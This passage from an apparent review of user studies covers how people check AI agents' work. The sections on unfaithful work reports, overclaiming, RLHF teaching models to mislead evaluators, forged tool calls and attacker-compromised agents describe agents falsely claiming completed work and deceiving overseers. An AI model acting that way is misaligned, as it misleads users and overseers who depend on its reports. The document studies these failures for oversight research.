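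Screenshots are also poor evidence of what the agent failed to find. Across this study and the next, people judged ten different wrong results. In three, the agent reported that nothing met the criteria when something did, and two more were lists with valid entries missing. Users have to search for themselves to find such errors. One participant said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

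### A checklist linked to the evidence

For the last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the requirements and assumptions with the full trace in a new interface. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or assumption scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot, where the researchers had highlighted the important part.

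Twelve new participants each judged the same eight results, four with the new interface and four with a close copy of the ordinary Magentic-UI trace. Half of the results in each set of four were wrong. The agent now ran on GPT-5, a leading model at the time. The researchers balanced which set went with which interface, so a difference in difficulty between the sets could no longer explain the outcome. Participants had about five minutes per result and could use the web freely. They then judged the result correct or incorrect and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

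The researchers report the differences as Hedges' *g*, which expresses a gap between two averages in standard deviations, with a correction for small samples:

*g* = (1 − 3/(4*f* − 1)) × (average with new interface − average with old) / *s*

For two separate groups of answers, *s* is their pooled standard deviation and *f* is the total number of answers minus two. When participants correctly rejected a wrong result, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the gap is −41/62, or about −0.67 standard deviations. There were 13 such answers with each interface, so the correction factor is 0.97 and *g* is about −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

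| Outcome | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken to reject a wrong result | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Accuracy over all results | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong result | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, or from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. The published averages are precise enough to reconstruct how those judgements divide up:

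| Judgement | Cases, old interface | Average confidence | Cases, new interface | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result rejected | 13 | 3.54 | 13 | 4.23 |
| Wrong result accepted | 11 | 3.64 | 11 | 4.82 |
| Right result accepted | 22 | 5.05 | 24 | 4.71 |
| Right result rejected | 2 | 1.50 | 0 | – |

The detection rate was therefore 13 in 24 (54%) with either interface. The whole gain in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms. Participants found errors somewhat faster, but they didn't find more of them.

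The change in confidence may matter more. With the old interface, people were much less confident about wrong results they accepted (3.64) than about right ones (5.05), so rechecking the answers they felt least sure of would have given them a fair chance of catching a mistake. With the new interface, they were about as confident in wrong results as in right ones, so their confidence would not have helped them decide what to recheck. Confidence was also a poor guide in *Looks Fine to Me*.

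Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have raised users' confidence, but they didn't test the interface without them. The explanation is plausible because the checklist could repeat the agent's mistakes in what looked like an independent check. The researchers made the checklist by hand but based it on the agent's own reasoning, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist showed a green tick too.

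Participants also tended to check whatever had a clear answer. Nine of the twelve checked the arithmetic, and several checked whether the screenshots matched the text, while missing an error elsewhere. The sums can be correct even when one of the numbers is wrong, as in the made-up aquarium example. Like the programmers who reran the supplied example, participants had chosen a check they could do.

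#### How far to trust twelve people

The intervals are wide. The interval for time saved includes zero, and the interval for confidence only just excludes it. The researchers also compared several subsets of the answers, which makes it more likely that one would stand out by chance. They acknowledge that the study had little statistical power and therefore report effect sizes rather than significance tests.

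The interface may still have affected detection, even though the detection rates were equal. With 24 wrong results per interface, the true difference could be as large as 28 percentage points in either direction, if we again treat each answer as independent. The uncertainty could be larger because each person judged several results.

The participants worked for a technology company and had used agents before. Like Anthropic's staff in the marketplace experiment, they may have known better than most people where an agent tends to fail. They also had free use of a browser, and many did the task themselves. This may have narrowed the difference between the two interfaces, and it probably raised the detection rate above what it would be at home. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life, especially when little was at stake.

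The 39%, 52% and 65% come from experiments with GPT-4o, which is a good reason not to apply them to current agents. A newer model would get some of those questions right, and its remaining errors might be harder to spot. But people still accepted nearly half of the wrong results in the final study, which used GPT-5. A better agent would also produce fewer wrong results, which would probably make them easier to miss.

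The new interface also had no working product behind it. In practice, another model would have to write the requirements, find the assumptions and highlight the evidence. If it overlooked an assumption, the user would see a shorter and more reassuring list. Two participants worried about this when a result came with few or no assumptions.

### Editing the plan and approving the steps

All three displays of the finished record come too late if the agent has already spent money. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied what happens when people can intervene earlier. The experiment, led from Delft University of Technology, had 248 participants from the online platform Prolific and used an agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model at the time.

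The agent wrote a numbered plan for each of six everyday tasks and then carried it out step by step in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan and others had to accept it. Separately, some could approve, correct or replace each action, while others could not interrupt the agent. This gave four groups of about 60 people. The researchers chose three tasks for which the agent's plan was flawed and three for which it was right.

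| Task | Plan | Correct results, no involvement | Correct results, involvement in both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency transactions | Flawed | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 78% | 75% |
| TV repair booking | Flawed | 44% | 52% |
| Weekday alarm | Right | 95% | 82% |
| Return flight | Right | 98% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Right | 6% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 56% |

The averages are nearly the same because involvement helped with some tasks and harmed others. In the currency task, the user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars. The plan combined both transactions in one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always left one out. Anyone who split the step in two had a chance of success, though few did. In the Japan task, the plan was sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Only people who could intervene during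 execution could fix this.

In the alarm task, people damaged a plan that was already right. Among those who couldn't intervene in the execution, the share of correct alarms fell from 95% to 75% when they could edit the plan. Users who can make changes will sometimes see a mistake where there is none and change something that was correct. The better the agent's plans are, the larger the share of their edits that will do harm. He and colleagues found that involvement in the execution had more consistent benefits, although it clearly improved the results only in the trip task.

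#### Trust in plans that couldn't work

He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome. They hypothesized that people who edited plans would judge them more critically and place their trust more accurately, but the data didn't support this. Involvement in the execution didn't significantly affect the accuracy of participants' trust either.

According to the published rates, the 127 people who couldn't edit the plan distrusted about 13% of the flawed plans and about 13% of the correct plans. Taken at face value, this is a sensitivity (*d′*) of zero, meaning that their distrust was unrelated to whether the plan was flawed. This measure is a little unfair to them, because the flawed credit card plan usually led to the right result anyway, so it was reasonable to trust it.

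The currency plan is a cleaner test because it never worked unless someone edited it. In the group with no involvement, only 11% distrusted the plan, but 48% distrusted the execution. Many people who missed the problem in the plan apparently noticed it once the agent had carried out only one of the two transactions. About half still trusted the outcome, even though the user had asked for both.

The researchers think the plans were convincing because they were clearly structured and covered most of what the task required. One participant mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine". Accepting a plan for that reason is the same mistake as accepting a web search because its steps seem logical, except that it happens before the work is done. People who had used automatic assistants more, or who were generally inclined to trust them, were slightly worse at judging when to trust the execution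 (rank correlations of −0.20 and −0.17).

Involvement also increased people's workload and lowered their confidence, whereas the Magentic-UI checklist made people more confident in results they should have rejected. One possible explanation is that editing a plan makes people aware of how much could go wrong, while a checklist leads them to assume that someone has already checked the results. Nobody has compared the two directly.

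The Delft sample was large enough to detect moderate effects, and its participants were closer to the general public than Microsoft's were. But the tasks were less realistic, since participants paid imaginary bills in a simulation and earned a bonus of £0.05 per good plan or correct result. The rule of one action per step is specific to this system, and a current agent would probably carry out both currency transactions from the same plan.

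### Larger studies and newer agents

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of people supervising an agent on the live web. It compared four ways of dividing the work between the user and the agent, with 48 participants. The choice of strategy affected how often users encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected whether they corrected them. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but users' success at intervening didn't improve as much.

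Agreeing on a plan first can greatly reduce harm even if users get no better at noticing harmful actions. Suppose an agent does something harmful in 20 of 100 tasks and the user stops 40% of these actions, so 12 get through. If agreeing on a plan halves the number of harmful actions and the user still stops 40%, only 6 get through. A company that counted only the harm would conclude that oversight had improved. That mistake matters if the agent later meets a situation the plan didn't cover, because the user is as likely to miss a harmful action as before.

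This result seems more favourable to plans than the Delft experiment, but the two studies measured different things. He and colleagues gave people a plan that was sometimes already perfect and measured whether their edits improved it. Chen and colleagues compared whole strategies on real websites, where agreeing early on what to do can prevent problems that people would otherwise have to detect.

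Other recent work focuses on building better traces and provides less evidence on whether people catch errors with them. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that shows the formula and data behind each step. If the user corrects a step, the agent redoes the later steps that depend on it. In the aquarium task, a display like this could show that the child's price was a typed-in number with no source. *AgentGUI* (2026) tested how quickly and accurately eight people could find information in a trace. Being able to find information helps with checking, but someone who can look up any step when asked may still not know which step to question, just as comments that described code assertions exactly didn't help programmers judge them.

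Interviews in the study by Chen and colleagues suggest that to intervene, people needed both the right controls and the recognition, while the agent was working, that a moment called for their judgement. Paying for something is such a moment, and Magentic-UI stops for approval before it pays. But leaving a residency box unticked doesn't look like a decision, and asking the user about every choice this small would take up much of the time she hoped to save.

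## Experiments in which the agent gives a false account of its work

Few people closely read the trace of what an agent did, and many users rely instead on the agent's shorter report of its own work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out that this report often becomes the main account of what an agent has changed and tested. They describe a real coding session in which a user asked an agent to fix errors about missing database tables. The agent added some code and reported that this "ensures tables exist". The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every database command it was supposed to run.

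A false report makes a fault harder to notice because the user has no reason to run a check that she thinks the agent has already run. If she looks for evidence anyway, she will probably start with the agent's description, which contains the same mistake.

An agent may give a false report because it is mistaken, for example because it tested the wrong version of a program. Its training may have rewarded reports that looked successful, whether or not it had done the work. Or an outsider may have tampered with the agent so that it works against its user. The user may see the same confident report in each case, but the remedies differ. If the agent is mistaken, asking it to look again may be enough, as it was with the missing tables. Asking is less likely to work if training has favoured successful-looking answers, and it is almost useless if an attacker controls the agent's replies.

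### How often agents claim work they haven't done

Yang and colleagues studied how common false reports are in ordinary work, using 435 randomly chosen reports from recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. They compared each report with the record of what the agent had done before writing it. At least one claim was false or unsupported in 162 of the reports (37.2%), and 57 reports had three or more such claims. An agent can do a job well and still describe it wrongly, so the 37.2% isn't a failure rate for the work itself.

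The researchers also studied 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. One agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to the wrong place and reported "Done". Simple miscounts were rarer. One agent added four items to a list of six and reported a total of 14, and the user asked how that could be. Users describe similar cases elsewhere. Mittal and colleagues, for example, quote a Reddit user whose agent had skipped one of 15 files.

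Users had caught all 339 of these claims, so they may be easier to spot than other false claims. The published results don't include how many of the false claims in the random sample users noticed, so they give no detection rate. Dealing with a challenged claim took a median of three more user turns and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time, including some spent repairing the work.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured false claims under controlled conditions. They gave agents built on 12 models five jobs, such as a security audit, that involved reviewing a whole folder of files. Every model could process all the files at once, and nothing prevented the agents from opening them. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen a single line that appeared only in that file. Even so, agents left at least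 one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%).

| What the agent did | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews | Planted faults it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% | 58.2% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 213 | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and admitted it | 152 | 19.6% | 76.8% |
| Opened every file | 366 | – | 32.4% |

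The agents misled the user in 80.4% of incomplete reviews, either by claiming to have read everything or by not mentioning that they hadn't. The share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Among models from the same company, the more capable ones were no more honest about incomplete reviews.

A user could learn little from these reports about whether the agent had opened every file. Agents opened every file in 32% of all runs, in at most 37% of the runs where they admitted no gap (366 of 988), and in at most 47% of the runs where they explicitly claimed a complete review (366 of 775). Agents that admitted a gap missed the most planted faults, but their reports were much more useful because the user then knew that someone still had to read the remaining files.

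The rates depend on the jobs. Smyth and colleagues used large folders and scattered the evidence across them, partly because simpler folders didn't reliably produce false claims. They warn against applying the figures to all work by agents. An AI model classified the reports, although the researchers worked out directly from the records which files the agents had opened.

Laksh Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) includes results for AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. A database shows whether the agent did each task, without relying on its report. Among agents that explicitly signalled when they had finished, 75.8% of failures came with a false claim of success. False claims were more common on easier tasks, where agents declared success after very little exploration. This fits poorly with one explanation suggested by Smyth and colleagues, that agents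 overclaim because finishing long or tedious work takes much more effort than claiming to have finished it.

The studies use different denominators, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. The 37.2% is a share of all reports, the 80.4% a share of incomplete reviews, and the 75.8% a share of failures. If an agent failed at 10% of its tasks and claimed success in 75.8% of those failures, about 7.6% of all its reports would falsely claim success.

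Asking another AI model to judge the work doesn't necessarily help. Advani found that AI judges treated confident language as evidence of success. On AppWorld, where the agents wrote no closing message, longer, more complicated series of actions misled the judges instead. Even the best judge did little better than chance there.

Yang and colleagues got much better results by having GPT-6 Astra check each claim in a report against the record of the agent's work. With guidance on what kinds of discrepancy to look for, the model detected 87.0% of the false or unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the sound ones. When they asked it only whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it detected 59.7% and wrongly flagged 4.2%. The record therefore contained the evidence needed to expose most of the false or unsupported claims, but a user would have had to check it claim by claim.

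### When training rewards looking right

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds they rate highly. If raters sometimes mistake wrong answers for right ones, the training may reward whatever misled them.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model's faults harder to detect. They used two small models that are now long out of date. A version of Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, while a version of DeepSeek-Coder wrote programs.

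For the questions, the researchers automated the ratings with a second model that imitated human judgements. They tried two versions, one trained on judgements of this task and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI answers. For the programs, they rewarded the model if its code passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

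Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after this training, without knowing which were which. The 35 people who judged the answers had three minutes for each one and could consult the passage. The ten engineering and computer science students who judged the programs had ten minutes for each one and could run it on their own examples. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs they caught |
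|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific ratings | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| Questions, general ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

The last column is 100% minus the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, which Wen and colleagues call the false positive rate. After training, the models' answers and programs were hardly more often correct, but evaluators approved them more often. With the task-specific ratings, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

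Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't making less effort. But the trained model's faulty programs often passed all of these tests, whereas faulty programs from before the training typically failed the first one. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people missed faults mainly because they chose checks that couldn't reveal them. In this experiment, training had favoured programs that passed the kind of check people tend to choose.

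#### Whether ordinary training has this effect

Later work has cast doubt on how far these results apply to normal training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original code and found that it kept only the first 482 tokens of passages that averaged about 5,000. According to a check with GPT-4o, roughly 87% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The model that supplied the ratings didn't see the passage. Under these conditions, training could still reward answers for being persuasive but hardly for being correct.

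Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the version with general ratings. They supplied the full passages, switched to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while in the original experiment it had stayed at around 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its ratings rose. The cut passages therefore can't fully explain the original result.

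The critique has gaps too, since Chandna and colleagues retrained only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the human evaluation. They found a milder form of the same problem in the programming task, where the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Wen's team told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators don't have time to check long texts.

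The critique doesn't change the fact that the evaluators missed more faults in the trained models' work, but it casts doubt on whether a model trained with adequate information would have learned to produce such work. Chandna and colleagues still consider the underlying risk plausible, especially for future models.

According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI blamed false claims by its o3 model on automatic graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released later, still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Smyth and colleagues also suggest an explanation that doesn't require faulty graders. If the training tasks were so easy that a model always did the work it reported, training would not have taught it the difference between finishing a job and claiming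 to have finished it. They didn't test either explanation.

Agents can also falsify the trace. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of forged tool calls. The agents expected an automatic scorer to read the transcripts. This case is extreme, but because of it, an agent's trace can't always be treated as independent evidence.

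### When an outsider has compromised the agent

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied whether people notice when someone has turned their agent against them. The 303 participants, recruited online, each used an agent for three of nine simulated tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report, answering email or comparing fares. The researchers had compromised the agent in every task, making it overstate a competitor's fare, for example, or unfairly favour one candidate.

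After finishing all three tasks, participants answered open-ended questions, such as whether they had noticed "anything unusual or questionable" in the agent's output. The researchers counted both "Yes" and "Unsure" as noticing the deception. They separately measured how often people could also describe the attack correctly, which is a much stricter test because someone could see that a fare was wrong without knowing that an attacker was responsible.

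Every participant saw one of three kinds of warning:

| Warning | Noticed something unusual |
|---|---|
| A notice at the start | 8.6% |
| A reminder with each of the agent's replies | 20.0% |
| A pop-up that interrupted when the output was suspicious | 25.0% |

The widely quoted 8.6% is thus the result for the weakest warning, under which only 2.7% identified the attack correctly. The 8.6% is probably a share of tasks, although Li and colleagues describe it as a share of participants. The paper gives the size of the group with this warning as 101 in one place and 183 in another, and 8.6% of either number isn't a whole number of people. The researchers also count 85 of the 303 participants (28%) as having perceived an attack, which is far too many if the percentages in the table refer to people.

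More seriously, the published design includes no group with an honest agent, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. If people had also answered "Yes" or "Unsure" about 8% of honest work, the 8.6% would mean they could hardly tell an honest agent from a dishonest one. Some participants may also have noticed a problem in an early task and forgotten it before they answered the questions.

The experiment also can't show how often agents deceive people in ordinary use, because that depends on how often attackers compromise tasks, which it didn't measure. For example, if attackers compromised one task in 10,000 and users missed 91.4% of the attacks, about nine tasks in 100,000 would end in an unnoticed deception.

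#### How users' judgement failed

Li and colleagues used participants' comments and behaviour to identify six ways in which judgement failed:

- People concentrated so hard on the task that they paid no attention to anything else.
- They checked the agent's first few results and trusted the rest.
- They found the agent so useful that they disregarded the risks.
- They took warnings as a sign that the system was well designed.
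- They assumed that an agent that performed well must also be safe.
- They became less careful after good experiences.

Knowing that a task was risky didn't help participants much. They rated the medical task as the most dangerous, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed something unusual in it only 7.3% of the time. People who had said beforehand that they often double-checked AI output did no better than the others (8.3% against 8.2%), and neither did people who were confident they could spot problems.

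Participants who reported low trust in the agent during the task noticed something unusual 23.2% of the time, compared with 7.0% for the rest. Li and colleagues see this as evidence that a sceptical attitude protects people. But someone who has seen the agent make a suspicious claim will trust it less, so the lower trust may result from noticing.

#### When expertise didn't help

People with advanced IT or coding expertise noticed something unusual less often than other participants (6.8% against 9.6% when the notice was at the start). On one coding task, none of the experts noticed anything, compared with 8.1% of the others. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox" and think experts concentrated on the quality of the output and assumed the agent had worked properly.

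The evidence for a disadvantage is weak. With groups of this size, a gap between 6.8% and 9.6% could easily be due to chance, and the 8.1% on the coding task may reflect only three people out of 37. The difference by education is larger, with 4.6% for people with a master's degree or doctorate and 10.7% for the rest (*p* = 0.003), but a higher degree isn't the same as expertise in the task.

Even if expertise did no harm here, it didn't visibly help. In *Looks Fine to Me*, by contrast, better programmers fixed more of the planted faults. Skill at judging code may help less when the code reads well and the problem lies in how the agent reached its recommendation.

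#### Which warnings worked

Only 24% of the people who got the notice at the start remembered seeing it, so it is unlikely to have protected the rest. The repeated reminder and the pop-up did much better, and the difference between them is small enough to be due to chance. Because the study has no false-alarm rate, it is unclear whether the warnings made people better at recognising deception or just more willing to call something questionable.

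The pop-up helped most when the output was easy to check. Compared with the notice, it raised the share of people who noticed something from 6.3% to 40% for a cover letter and from 9.8% to 50% for a web search. The increase was smaller for travel fares (7.9% to 15%) and email (9.3% to 15%). These percentages probably rest on about 20 people per task, but the pattern makes sense, because an interruption can't help users who have no quick way to check the output. A real product would also have to recognise suspicious output before it could interrupt anyone.

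Warnings also reassured some people who missed the deception. Many of those who had seen the reminder or the pop-up trusted agents more after the experiment than before it, and one said that the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". The green ticks in the Magentic-UI checklist may have had a similar effect. Over 90% of participants who noticed something after a reminder or pop-up said they would be more cautious in future, but the researchers didn't follow up to check whether they were.

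## Experiments on learning how reliable an AI is

Someone who misses individual faults may still learn that an AI is unreliable after seeing enough of its results, and then check it more carefully or stop using it. Most experiments on this kind of learning use AI advisers or scripted answers instead of agents. An adviser offers an answer that the person can accept or reject, and the researchers know whether it is right. An agent's work takes longer to judge and may contain faults that nobody ever finds, so people probably learn about agents more slowly than about the AI in these experiments.

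### When people see the right answer every time

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave people nearly ideal conditions for learning. 240 adults in the United States used a simulated AI assistant for three kinds of task. The assistant was right 30% of the time when judging whether a sentence was grammatical, 60% when planning a day trip and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task, in random order. In every round they either answered themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw both the correct answer and the AI's. They also estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

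Participants changed their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. The researchers' standard was Bayes' rule, which here treats a person's opening estimate as if it rested on *n* earlier results. After the *t*-th real result, the estimate should change by

(outcome − current estimate) / (*n* + *t*)

where the outcome is 100 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The researchers worked out *n* by asking participants beforehand how far a single right or wrong answer would move them. Many of these answers were inconsistent, but the result hardly depended on how strictly the researchers excluded them (participants moved 47% to 52% of the correct distance).

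Suppose a user expects the grammar assistant to be right 70% of the time, as firmly as if she had already seen it get seven of ten sentences right. The assistant then gets three of the next ten right. Counting those imagined earlier results, it has been right ten times out of twenty, so her estimate should fall to 50%. If she moves only half as far at each step, her estimate will be 60%, twice the true rate of 30%.

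Participants acted on these estimates. When someone's estimate was 40 points higher, the odds that she let the AI answer were about twice as high. Confidence in her own ability had roughly the opposite effect. At the same estimate, people were also much more likely to delegate the picture questions than the grammar questions. So they relied more on the AI where it was better, though the tasks also differed in other ways.

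#### Missed faults look like successes

Users of agents seldom get to see the correct answer after a task. Biswas and colleagues point out that users of many AI tools quickly find out whether the output was right, for instance when code fails to run. But this helps only with visible failures, since a user who overlooks a silent defect will count the task as a success.

If an agent is right 60% of the time and its user catches 40% of its failures, it will seem to her to be right 84% of the time, no matter how long she uses it. This may also lead her to check less. In the illustrative model of checking time used earlier, a user who knows that her agent is right 60% of the time checks each task for 11.6 minutes and catches 69% of the failures. If she then estimates the agent's reliability only from the failures she caught, she will put it at 72.5% and cut her checking to 7.9 minutes. She then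 catches fewer failures, so she raises her estimate again. Although the agent hasn't improved, repeated revisions reduce her checking to 5.6 minutes, then 3.1, then none.

A user could avoid this by allowing for the faults she misses, but she would need to know roughly what share of the faults she catches. The people who supervised a coding agent with planted faults seem to have had little idea of this. Their confidence hardly changed even after they learned which of their solutions had failed, which fits the slow updating that Biswas and colleagues found.

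### When the tasks differ

People use the same AI for many kinds of work, so they have to generalise from the tasks where they have seen it succeed or fail. Biswas and colleagues found that participants carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. Someone who ended a task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next with an estimate about 3 points higher.

Part of this link may exist only because some people rate everything highly. When the researchers compared each participant only with herself, the link shrank to 0.4 points and was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.41). That is a demanding test, because each person changed tasks only twice. The random order of the tasks provides better evidence. According to the published estimates, people who had just used the AI at 90% accuracy began the next task about 5 points more optimistic than people who had just used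 it at 30%. The carry-over therefore seems real but small.

The researchers count any carry-over as an error, because a rational person would judge each unrelated task afresh. This standard is strict, since the participants used the same AI throughout and could reasonably infer a little about how it would do on one task from how it did on the last. People also don't generalise to everything. Vafa and colleagues (2024), discussed in *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025), found that people used a language model's performance in maths to judge its ability in physics, but not in literature.

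Dreyfuss and Raux studied a more specific mistake, assuming that an AI finds the same things hard as people do, which they call human projection. The researchers gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, August 2023 version) 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test. It got 82% right, and did about as well on problems that most people failed as on those that nearly everyone solved. The 911 participants who predicted its results overestimated it on the easiest problems, where they expected about 90%, and underestimated it on the hardest, where they expected about 65%.

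Participants then saw ChatGPT's result on one problem and revised their prediction for another. A success on one of the problems hardest for people raised their estimate about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest. A failure on an easy problem lowered it about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

#### A worked example

Suppose a user thinks that an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak. She judges it by human standards and so assumes these success rates:

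| | Tasks easy for people | Tasks hard for people |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AI | 95% | 60% |
| Weak AI | 70% | 10% |

In fact, a strong AI is right 90% of the time and a weak one 60%, however hard the task is for people. The user sees the AI succeed at a hard task. By her assumptions, the chance that it is strong rises to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.10), or 86%. With the true rates it would rise only to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.60), or 60%. The other cases work the same way:

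| What she sees | Her estimate that the AI is strong | Correct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a hard task | 86% | 60% |
| Success on an easy task | 58% | 60% |
| Failure on a hard task | 31% | 20% |
| Failure on an easy task | 14% | 20% |

After the AI succeeds on a hard task, she expects it to get 91% of easy tasks right, but the correct figure is 78%. She will probably check its routine work too little. After it fails on an easy task, she expects it to get only 17% of hard tasks right, but the correct figure is 66%. She may then do the hard tasks herself, although the AI could have done most of them.

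These are mistakes only where the tasks that are hard for the AI differ from those that are hard for people. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and its results on school maths don't show how current agents compare with us in this respect. But today's agents are also uneven in what they do well. In the document-editing benchmark described at the beginning, models were far more reliable with Python code than with most other documents. A user impressed by an agent's programming could easily trust it too much with her accounts.

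#### Sixty decisions with feedback

Dreyfuss and Raux also tested whether experience corrects the mistake. In each of 60 rounds, participants gave a maths problem to either a random person or an AI, then learned whether the one they had picked solved it. The problems were either blue or green. People solved 78% of the blue ones and 23% of the green ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. At the end, participants chose who should solve ten more problems of each colour, and the best choice was people for blue and the AI for green.

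The researchers presented the AI to 59 participants as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For another 58, they called it a black box and avoided describing it in human terms.

| Presentation | Made the best choice | Used the AI for everything |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 55% | 34% |
| Black box | 73% | 15% |

The researchers conclude that the human-like presentation encouraged projection. Participants who saw Morgan do better than people on hard problems concluded that it must be better on easy ones too. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black-box presentation also reduced the share who used the AI for everything, but it didn't increase the share who made the best choice. Many of those participants seem to have misjudged which problems people found hard, so the researchers labelled the problems more clearly the second time.

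Bad luck could also explain some of the wrong choices. If a participant gave 15 of the 30 blue problems to people and 15 to the AI, the AI would do at least as well as the people about 30% of the time by chance, even though people were 12 percentage points better on average. Someone who stopped giving the AI blue problems would learn nothing more about how well it did on them. The mistake also made little difference to the expected number of correct answers, which was 13.2 out of 20 for using the AI for everything and 14.4 for the best choice.

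Dreyfuss and Raux ran an experiment with Dewey, a real chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed 905 parents and expectant parents real conversations in which Dewey had given a useless answer. Some participants saw errors a person might make, much like answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install it. Others saw stranger answers that were just as useless, as if Dewey had recommended baby food. The strange errors reduced trust by 75% more, and 39% of the participants who saw them then asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the humanlike errors. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so the strange errors put participants off a good product.

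This may help reconcile slow updating with older evidence that people overreact to mistakes. Biswas and colleagues cite Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who found that people avoided even a superior algorithm after seeing it err. People may lose a great deal of trust in an AI after a mistake that looks absurd by human standards, but too little after an ordinary one. They would then trust an agent that makes plausible errors in routine work for longer than they should.

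### When people know how good the AI is

A company could tell users how reliable its AI is. Two older experiments compared people who had a better AI with people who had a worse one, when both groups knew which they had. One of the experiments also included people who didn't know.

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, had 545 people read transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American television show from the 1950s. In each, three contestants claimed to be the same person, and two were lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts. They then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them, without learning whether any guess was right. The AI was right in one, two or three of the five transcripts, while random guessing would be right a third of the time. The researchers told only some participants how accurate their AI was.

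| AI's accuracy | Final guesses when accuracy was hidden | Final guesses when accuracy was shown |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Worse than people's own | No drop |
| 40% | Slightly worse, possibly by chance | No better than people's own |
| 60% | Better | Better |

People with the adviser that was 20% accurate would have done better to ignore it, but those who didn't know its accuracy had no way to find this out. Bhattacharya and colleagues asked participants how many of the AI's guesses they thought were right, and concluded that people relied on the poor advisers because they expected too much of them. The good adviser was about as accurate as participants expected, so telling them its accuracy changed little. Biswas and colleagues later found that people delegate according to their own estimates of accuracy, which supports this explanation.

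All three advisers' guesses came from one set-up based on GPT-4, which guessed correctly on 56% of 132 transcripts. The researchers created the "poor" adviser by picking mostly transcripts that the set-up had got wrong. People also did worse than chance on those transcripts, so comparing the poor adviser with the good one also means comparing harder transcripts with easier ones. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between people who were shown the adviser's accuracy and people who weren't, because both groups read the same transcripts.

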